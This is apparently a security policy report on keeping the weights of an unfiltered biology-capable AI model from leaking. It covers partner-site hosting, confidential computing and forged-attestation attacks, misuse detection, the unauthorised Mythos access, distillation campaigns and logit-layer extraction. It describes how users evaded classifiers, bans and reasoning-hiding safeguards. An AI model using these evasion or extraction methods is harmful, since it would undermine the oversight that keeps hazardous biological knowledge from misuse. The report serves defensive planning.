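Many possible partners already handle things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government to keep certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must keep an inventory and report any theft or loss. It also needs approval before sending a sample to anyone else.

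These rules would be a useful starting point for the model because they already identify institutions with a legitimate need and staff who have passed a background check. But they concern freezers and sealed rooms, so a laboratory can follow them while running a badly protected computer network. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing from an inventory as it would if someone stole a vial, though the theft of a tiny sample might not show up there either.

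Laboratories have a mixed record of keeping pathogens secure. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, although an international agreement allowed only two laboratories to keep the virus. In 2015, the US military discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending live anthrax to dozens of laboratories for more than a decade, in the belief that the spores were dead. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the source of the anthrax.

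These failures happened to well-funded specialists, and each has an equivalent for weights: a forgotten copy, a file that contains more than the sender thinks, and an insider with authorized access. But they are rare cases from decades of work at many laboratories, so they are weak evidence of the yearly chance of a failure at a typical site.

NIST SP 800-171 is closer to what a partner would need. This US government standard protects sensitive but unclassified information on the computers of contractors, including universities with defence contracts. RAND includes it, or something equivalent, in SL3. The version RAND cites has 110 requirements, covering areas such as access, logging and staff training. RAND also recommended adopting a stricter defence department certification once the department finished writing it. The final rules, published in October 2024, add 24 requirements for top-tier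 organisations.

Some universities have had trouble meeting the basic standard. In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts with the defence department and NASA. In 2025, the Georgia Institute of Technology's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over similar allegations, including that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research had gone without antivirus software for years. Neither settlement established liability. Whistleblowers brought both cases, which suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a partner's own account of its security. Two cases can't show how common such failures are, but the standard involved is only one item on RAND's list for SL3.

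Even a security firm can be breached. In December 2020, the American security company FireEye disclosed that hackers working for a state had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. Like a model with strong hacking skills, those tools could help attackers break into other systems.

### The case for a local copy

Some institutions have data that they can't or won't send to a developer's servers. A hospital may hold patient records that the law or its own ethics committee requires it to keep on site, and a government laboratory may work with classified samples. During an outbreak, a health agency may be unwilling to send an unpublished viral sequence to a foreign company. These institutions can use a model on such data only if they have a copy of the weights to run on site.

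Others worry about continuity. A developer can go bankrupt, raise its prices, suffer an outage or retire the version a laboratory has based two years of work on. If a country's biodefence teams depend on one company's servers, any of these could disrupt their work during an outbreak. A local copy keeps working if the site has the staff and chips to run it.

Hosted-only access also lets the developer or its government decide what counts as legitimate research. When guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in, the company could turn to open-weight models. A virologist with hosted-only access has no such option if the developer closes the account, whether by choice or on its government's orders. Scientists in countries with poor relations with the United States have particular reason to want a copy of the weights that nobody can switch off.

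Full access also lets outside scientists look for dangerous knowledge that the developer's own tests may have missed. In their letter to Meta, the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law acknowledged that providing a full model allows research and testing that are harder to do with closed systems.

These are good reasons to give some institutions a copy, but not to give one to everybody who asks. Continuity requires only one or two well-protected backups. If the developer's copy has a 2% chance of leaking each year and a national laboratory's copy has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one leaks is about 3%, compared with 35% when 20 partners also hold copies at 2% each. Sensitive data is a stronger argument for more sites, because each hospital or laboratory has its own. But many of them could use an ordinary open-weight model for work that doesn't involve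 hazardous virology.

Government laboratories that protect classified work are the most plausible hosts. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at two other national laboratories. Such laboratories already have guards, cleared staff and secure networks, which a university would have to add. But hosting a model there doesn't help a university virologist who lacks a clearance, or a foreign scientist who wants independence from the American government as much as from an American company.

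## Can an outside institution run the model without being able to copy it?

A partner can run a model on its own premises without having a readable copy of the weights. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only protected hardware can decrypt them, build the model into a sealed machine, or run it in a guarded room in the partner's building. Any of these would make casual copying much harder. But today's commercial hardware offers little protection against someone who can open the computer and attach a device to it.

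### How encrypted weights run on a partner's machine

With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory using keys that nobody else on the machine can read, including the administrator. AMD and Intel offer this on their server processors. Nvidia extends it to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the work of running an AI model. Cloud customers use it mainly to hide their data from the cloud provider. A developer could use it to hide the weights from a partner:

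1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the partner. A dishonest administrator can copy the file but can't use it without the key.
2. The partner starts the developer's program in the protected area. The administrator can start an altered program instead, but it will have a different digital fingerprint.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their software and settings, a step called attestation. The administrator can block the reports but can't change them without invalidating the signatures.
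4. The developer's server checks the reports. If they show the right program on genuine, up-to-date chips, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The administrator can see that a message arrived but can't read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers users' questions. The administrator can switch the machine off or note when people use it, but can't read the weights from memory.

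Nvidia's version also encrypts the connections between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the reports pass the checks.

Confidential computing would probably have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which people posted files they could open. Suppose that 70% of the 2% yearly risk at each partner site comes from leaks like these, stray backups and lost laptops. If it stopped all of them, each site's yearly risk would fall to 0.6%, and the yearly chance of at least one leak among 20 sites would fall from 33% to about 11%.

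The developer still has to write a safe program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) emphasises that the technology protects the environment a program runs in, but not the program itself. If a bug lets users export parts of the memory, encryption won't stop them. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, which current AI chips can't prevent. The developer therefore can't let partners run whatever code they like on the weights.

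### What an expiring key can do

The developer can also make access temporary. For example, the program could require a new signed permission from the developer's server every day and erase the weights from memory if none arrived. The program shouldn't rely on the machine's own clock, which an administrator might be able to set back. If the partnership ended or someone found a flaw in the chips, the developer would stop sending permissions, leaving the partner with an encrypted file it couldn't open.

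An expiring permission doesn't stop someone from using weights they have already extracted. Daily renewal also requires a connection to the developer, which an isolated laboratory doesn't have, and it removes the independence that some partners want from a local copy. A month-long permission would let a laboratory keep working through an outage, but the developer might then have to wait a month to cut off a partner it no longer trusted.

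### Attacks that cost less than $1,000

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with brief access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the attacks.

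Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory, for less than €50. Their attack, Battering RAM, uses it to access protected areas of memory on Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, work only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked machines with the newer DDR5 memory. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, though earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server and could use it to sign false attestation reports for any computer. They then presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs, including a front end for a language model, without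 any protection.

The researchers didn't steal any weights, but a thief who could forge reports might steal them without having to read hundreds of gigabytes through an interposer. If the developer's server accepted a forged report, it would send the key to an unprotected computer, where the thief could decrypt the weights and copy them.

The GPU's own protection may not stop an outside institution from copying the model, because Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. *C8s* (2026) describes a system that checks the processor and GPU reports together, but the combined check is only as reliable as the processor's report.

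*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the core of the operating system. The equipment would cost no more than the $1,000 that RAND allows for its weakest class of attacker, although most amateurs would lack the skill to use it. An outside thief would have to break into both the building and the software, but a partner's administrator may already have access to both.

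*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes another attack, which requires no physical access. Shen and Qin took control of the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips and extracted the secret used to generate the chips' signing keys, which let them forge attestation reports for any version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The attacker must fully control the host computer and be able to replace its firmware, as a partner's administrator often can. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with AMD's current form of protection, so a developer could refuse to send keys to those chips.

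### The vendors' replies

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product. Intel also treats them as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). In response to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel recommended an optional memory setting on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to check how well a machine is physically protected before trusting it.

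AMD also saw no need to act on the final stage of the software-only attack. The company told Shen and Qin that the attack depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

Fully fixing the memory encryption would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't make the change on existing processors through an update. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and a large language model may need hundreds of gigabytes. Intel moved to the weaker method on servers to support up to 1 TB.

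Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) describes new protections layered over older components, a design that gives attackers more places to look for flaws.

### Why physical access matters more at a partner site

The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents machines in a well-guarded data centre, because someone has to install the interposer by hand, and guards and locked racks make that difficult. A developer that runs the model in its own data centre has the same advantage.

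The people who control a partner site are among those the developer wants to stop from copying the model. They choose who repairs the servers and who has a key to the room. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as one way to gain access to the hardware.

Chuang and colleagues found a similar problem in cryptocurrency networks that accept any computer that passes attestation, wherever it is. Some have since begun to check that machines are in secure locations, or to accept only specific processors known to be in them. A developer could likewise send keys only to processors it had bought, inspected and installed itself. This would block forged reports from unknown computers, but the partner's staff would still have access to the approved computers.

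### A sealed appliance

A sealed appliance is designed to protect the weights even when the people around it can't be trusted. Banks store cryptographic keys in small devices of this kind, called hardware security modules, which erase the keys if sensors detect an attempt to open or drill into the case. The device that RAND proposes for SL5 would protect an entire model in the same way. Erasing one short key would make hundreds of gigabytes of encrypted weights on a disk unreadable almost immediately, though the appliance would also have to clear any decrypted weights from its working memory.

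A model is much harder to seal in tamper-resistant hardware than a cryptographic key. A hardware security module, which stores keys, can fit on a single card, while a server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts and needs powerful cooling. The cooling vents and pipes could give an attacker a way in. A technician can't replace a faulty part without opening the case, so the developer would have to swap the whole appliance or supervise the repair. If a false alarm erased the weights on the appliance, the partner's work would be interrupted, but the developer would still have the originals.

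The SL5 draft calls for tamper-resistant AI chips, which could help. The draft lists erasure as one possible response to tampering but leaves the exact mechanism to the developer. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection during design and manufacture, because someone who alters a chip at the factory could bypass its other defences.

An attacker can spend plenty of time alone with even a well-made appliance. A state could take one apart in its own laboratory, learn what triggers the erasure and try again with another. The case also doesn't protect against flaws in the software that answers users' questions.

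### A guarded room run by the developer

The developer could instead rent a room in the partner's building, install its servers there and keep the partner's staff out. Researchers would send questions from terminals elsewhere in the building. A hospital could then use the model on patient records on site without giving its administrators access to the servers.

The rules from Thiergart and colleagues are for a developer's own facilities, but they give an idea of what such a room would involve. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and staff enter through two interlocking doors. The room has no windows unless safety rules require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

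The alarm rules come from US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it isn't. The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, so the walls and locks would have to delay an intruder until the guards arrived.

Keeping two people in the room around the clock, as the SL5 draft requires, takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff once holidays and sickness are included. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for security staff, they would cost $1.5 million a year per site, or $30 million for 20 sites. This is less than half the $72 million estimated for 20 separate SL3 security teams, but it doesn't include construction or the central team that would support the sites.

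The partner would still control the building's power and cooling, and the host country's government could order the guards to open the door. The partner would also have to trust the developer's staff with its data. Confidential computing could help by hiding the partner's records from the developer's administrators, much as it hides a customer's data from a cloud provider.

### Closed models already on outside premises

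OpenAI has carried out the plan for the Venado supercomputer that it announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for work that included guardrails against biological threats.

According to *The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter article reposted on a blog, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security officers brought the weights to Los Alamos that May in locked metal briefcases.

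Los Alamos National Laboratory announced no terms covering theft, control of the encryption keys or OpenAI's right to withdraw o3. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the laboratory's administrators could copy the weights. The public could already use o3 through ChatGPT, so a leak would have removed OpenAI's safeguards without exposing knowledge that the company had kept out of its public models. An unfiltered specialist model would need stricter terms because a leak could expose such knowledge.

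In April 2025, Google announced that customers would be able to run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres, on Nvidia Blackwell systems with confidential computing. An unfiltered model deployed this way would depend on the same processor protections that researchers have attacked.

### What each option stops

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and no one has tested the three options side by side.

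| Option | Casual copying | A determined insider at the partner | A state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on the partner's servers | Yes | Only if the insider can't open the server and the chips have no exploitable flaw | No |
| Sealed appliance | Yes | Probably, if someone can build one large enough | Might delay it |
| Developer-run room | Yes | Mostly, if the developer controls all access and repairs | Makes secret theft harder but can't stop a seizure |

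The best protection currently available at a partner site is probably a developer-run room containing servers with confidential computing. An insider would then have to get past the guards before attacking the hardware. A bribed member of the developer's own staff would still be a danger, so two people should be present whenever anyone opens a server.

Few hospitals or university laboratories are likely to have the space and money for such a room. In an ordinary server room, confidential computing would still prevent many accidental leaks, but the developer should assume that a skilled administrator who can open the machines could eventually get the weights. That is too much risk for a model whose hazardous knowledge isn't available elsewhere.

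## How much risk remains if the model is only hosted?

With hosted-only access, partner sites have no copy of the weights to leak. In the earlier example, this cuts the yearly chance of a leak from about 35% with 20 partner copies to 2%. The remaining 2% comes from the developer's own copy, and hosting doesn't reduce it. People can also misuse an account, or collect enough of the model's answers to train another model on them.

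### What a host can see and stop

A small programme needs few copies of the weights. A model of Beam's size runs on one server with eight chips, so two or three such servers and a backup might be enough for a few hundred professionals. Every query passes through these servers, so the developer can look for misuse and close accounts.

The best public evidence that this catches real misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

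In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

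A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges took place on two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Someone who had stolen the strongest model's weights could have used that model for all of the work.

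The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers let the work through. The other two involved toxins and venoms, and Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to block research on new compounds.

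Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in this kind of technical work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology is through programmes for trusted users. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs such a programme, but the cases support it. Identity checks would probably have kept out the resellers and people using made-up identities, but might not have stopped the bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic calls "a credible institutional context".

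Outsiders can't tell how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June, but that figure covers violations of all kinds. When its investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, they found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. They could do this only because Anthropic had kept records. The chikungunya platform had routed its traffic through a service with "zero data retention", which means nobody stores the queries. A host that offers such terms gives up much of its ability to investigate.

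A ban also limits an attacker less than Redwood Research's 99.4% chance of catching one might suggest. An attacker who spreads the 100 queries over 20 accounts is just as likely to be caught at least once, but may lose only one account when that happens. Vetting helps because a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address.

### The developer's own copy

Hosting leaves thieves with one main target, and they know where it is. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the figure does not show how many of the hackers wanted model weights or came close to getting any.

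But a developer with one site can spend more on defending it. At the salaries assumed earlier, the team of about 100 that RAND expects at SL4 would cost $15 million a year, compared with $72 million for SL3 teams at 20 partner sites. The developer would still have to pay for the special hardware and buildings, but would keep most of the saving.

### How outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers during testing. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations,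 for finding and fixing software flaws.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of them for that purpose. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI systems, had also revealed some of Anthropic's past practices. The group guessed the web address of Mythos Preview by combining the breached data with what they knew about the addresses of earlier Anthropic models. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group had previously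 accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

Guessing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model. The account suggests that the contractor's login, or the system it gave access to, also worked for a model that the group was not supposed to reach. If so, checking each user's permission for each model would have stopped the group.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The contractor's role, the use of the Mercor data and the group's claim that it was only curious all come from Bloomberg's reporting, which TechRadar says was based on documents and one person familiar with the matter.

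The incident was a leak of access, with no reported theft of weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the group out, whereas Meta could not recall LLaMA's leaked weights. In September, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models in the months since December. That fits the group's account of itself, though Anthropic may have missed some activity.

The group apparently used the model for two weeks before the news broke, and Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that its own monitoring may not have detected the access. Two weeks is long enough to send the few hundred queries that Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed a biological attack would need, and users would still have the answers after their account was closed.

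*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports his view. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 50 users, it is about 5%. Lindner also inferred, without offering evidence, that China must already have got into Mythos if a Discord group could.

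### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then trains a "student" model to produce the same answers to the same prompts. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

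Since February 2026, Anthropic has detected unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese companies. The figures below come from Anthropic, and the number of accounts does not always cover the same period as the number of exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
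| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a reselling service through a shell company. Resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model) stolen from real customers.

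The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic shows users only in summary. One made more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to expose the full reasoning, then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of US AI models. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and date the activity back to at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory's central claim, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. The agencies say Beijing tacitly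 encourages the practice but does not direct it.

Five companies appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. StepFun appears only on the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only on Anthropic's. The two accounts may not be independent, because AI companies share intelligence with the government, but the agencies also cover models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three steps the agencies want AI companies to take immediately: detect suspicious prompts and accounts, share intelligence with one another, and "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. The last step is a poor fit for a biosecurity model, where an open refusal would be safer. If the detector wrongly flagged a vetted virologist, the model would give her slightly wrong answers without telling her,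 and she might act on them during an outbreak.

Developers may not be able to rely on the courts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law gives them a clear basis to sue (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026).

Restricted access seems to have helped so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of the public Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. But according to CyberScoop, the agencies list Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled, so its safeguards may not have deterred everyone. Attackers also have little reason to go after a restricted model if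 they can get most of what they want from a public one. An unfiltered specialist model would give them more reason, because the public models would lack its virology.

### Could answers restore what filtering removed?

The campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. Someone could use the same method to copy virology knowledge from an unfiltered specialist model into a student model. The attacker would need to hold the student's weights, so it would have to be either an ordinary open-weight model or the filtered public model, if its developer has published it. A developer that lets customers fine-tune the filtered model on its servers would also have to check that nobody was using that service to restore the virology knowledge.

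The fine-tuning experiments with filtered models give only indirect evidence, because they used real documents and sequences instead of another model's answers. Answers might work better as training data, since they are already sorted, explained and free of irrelevant text. The attacker also wouldn't have to collect documents, which seems to be the most expensive part of reversing a filter.

EleutherAI's filtered models resisted training on up to 305 million tokens, or 305,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. A single user limited to 50 queries a day would need almost 17 years to collect that many, and ten users would need about 20 months. Glarou and Jaggi's smaller model recovered its ability to predict medical papers after training on only 100,000 tokens, or 100 answers, which one user could collect in two days. Their test was much easier than giving useful advice on virology, so recovering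 that ability would probably take well over 100 answers, but we can't tell from these experiments how many more.

Limits on a system's total output do little to prevent distillation. The SL4 example for a 1-terabyte model allows about 34,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. At that rate, an attacker would need 20 years to extract the weights but could collect 305 million tokens of answers in nine days.

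More worryingly, Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model became more capable in areas such as biology even when the exchanges used to train it contained little biology. Anthropic published no figures with this claim. One plausible explanation is that distillation improved the model's reasoning about facts it had already learned. If so, a model that had never learned virology would gain less, because better reasoning can't supply most missing facts.

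An attacker may not need to train anything, since a filtered public model can still use the specialist model's answers if someone pastes them into its prompt. An approved user could also pass the answers on. A few hundred leaked answers might help with only one project, though, while stolen weights would help with any number of projects.

### Recovering part of the weights

In model extraction, an attacker goes further than distillation and tries to work out the weights themselves. A language model's last step before choosing each token is to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies a weight matrix, W, by a list of d internal numbers, h, so the list of scores is z = Wh.

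If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and d is 2,000, each list contains 50,000 scores, but the lists can vary in only 2,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,000 lists can find d by counting those ways. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used this method to recover the last layer of two small, older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

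One layer is a small part of a large model, and stealing it would not give the attacker the model's knowledge of virology. RAND's experts rated full extraction as probably infeasible for anyone below OC4. A developer can block the known attack on the last layer by returning only text and not letting users see or adjust the model's scores. That is easy for a chatbot but awkward for a protein or genome model, whose users often want the scores.

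### What hosting costs the users

The host can read what its users send. For example, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. From those requests, Anthropic found that one customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras. Another had exposed working passwords and internal code from several large companies.

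Anthropic argues that what it learns about dual-use research can help governments prepare for threats. A health ministry with an unpublished viral sequence, or a laboratory with a patent to file, may not want an American company to learn about its work. Confidential computing could hide queries from the host's administrators. An automated monitor inside the protected area would release only suspicious queries for human review. Users would then have to trust the monitor, and investigators could no longer search old records for patterns it missed.

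Users of a hosted model also can't freely adapt it. The developer could fine-tune a version for them on its own servers, but they would have to give it their data. The developer would also need to screen that data and test each new version, because fine-tuning can remove refusals. Research on the model's internal workings is harder still, since the usual tools require access to the weights.

A host's safeguards can block legitimate users in an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face was blocked from using closed models to investigate a break-in and turned to open-weight ones. An approved account with looser safeguards might have avoided the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the break-in. Emergency approval within hours would be useful in any specialist programme.

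CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The Hugging Face case supports the companies' argument in security work but not in virology, where a defender can't respond to a new threat within hours and publishing an unfiltered model would undo the filtering.

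A government can also cut users off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national-security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled a less powerful, more widely released version of Mythos. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

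ENISA is a public body that defends against cyberattacks, the kind of user a vetted programme is meant for. It lost access for reasons unrelated to misuse. An order based on nationality would be especially damaging in biosecurity, where a single American laboratory may employ scientists from a dozen countries. A contract with the developer would not protect their access, because the developer has to obey the order.

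### Which controls help with which risk

Three controls would suit a small group of vetted users. A hardware login key is a small device that must be present at login and holds a secret that never leaves it, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. A per-user limit caps the number of queries each person can send. With named projects, users register what they are working on, and the monitors compare their queries with that description.

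| Risk | Hardware login key | Per-user limit | Named project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or API key | Stops most cases if every login requires the device | Reduces the damage | Makes unrelated queries stand out |
| Approved user who lets others in | Makes sharing harder | Reduces the damage | Makes unrelated queries stand out |
| Approved user with harmful aims | No help | Slows the work | Helps if the project doesn't provide cover |
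| Distillation | Makes thousands of false accounts impractical | Stops campaigns of millions of queries | Exposes broad, unfocused questioning |
| Theft of the weights from the developer | No help | No help | No help |
| Loss of service | No help | No help | No help |

These ratings are inferences from how the controls work. A hardware key would probably not have kept the Discord group out if the contractor's employee had willingly logged in for them. Programs that query the model automatically can't touch a hardware key each time, so the developer would have to tie the programs' API keys to particular machines.

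Alibaba's campaign averaged up to about 860 queries per account per day at its peak. With a daily limit of 50 queries per account, it would have needed about 17 times as many accounts, and in a vetted programme each would have needed a real person with credentials. But someone whose biological attack required 100 queries could still make them from one account in two days, so the developer also needs monitors and named projects.

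A project description can be false, or true and still misleading. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have registered their projects honestly.

The risks in the last two rows need other measures. Protecting the developer's copy requires security at SL3 or SL4, regardless of the controls on users. A backup at a well-guarded national laboratory would keep the model available through an outage or a bankruptcy. It would have helped ENISA only if the laboratory had been beyond the reach of the American order, and a developer would probably need the US government's permission to send the weights there.

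## Does a separate unfiltered model leave more to steal than the alternatives?

Even with hosted-only access, someone could steal the developer's copy of the specialist model. This creates a new risk if the developer would otherwise offer only a filtered model, but not if it would otherwise leave the hazardous knowledge in its public model and train that model to refuse, because a thief could then get the same knowledge from any server that runs the public model.

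### Five arrangements

A developer can handle hazardous knowledge in at least five ways:

- One unfiltered model serves everyone. It has the knowledge but refuses dangerous requests, and classifiers block some of what it would let through.
- A filtered model serves everyone, and nobody gets the hazardous knowledge from the developer.
- A filtered model serves the public, and an unfiltered specialist model serves vetted professionals.
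- One model holds the hazardous knowledge in a removable part of its weights. Only vetted users get the model with that part in place.
- A filtered model serves everyone, and vetted users can also give it restricted documents to read.

The table assumes a general model with 500 billion parameters, about the size of Reflection AI's Beam, stored at 4 bits per parameter. It also assumes that the removable part is 7% as large as the general model, as in Roland and colleagues' largest experiment, and that the documents take up as much space as EleutherAI's fine-tuning collection.

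| Arrangement | What there is to steal | Size | Copies needed | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered model | The public model | 250 GB | At least one on every serving cluster | All the knowledge, once the thief strips out the refusals |
| Filtered model only | No hazardous weights, though perhaps the removed documents | None, or 1.2 GB | None | General abilities, with the knowledge still to be put back |
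| Filtered model and specialist model | The specialist model | 250 GB | Two or three servers and a backup, plus any partner sites | All the knowledge |
| Removable part | The part and the general model it fits | 18 GB for the part | One wherever vetted users are served, or one on every cluster | All the knowledge, once the thief has both pieces |
| Filtered model and restricted documents | The document store | 1.2 GB | One store and a backup | Texts to read, paste into a prompt or train on |

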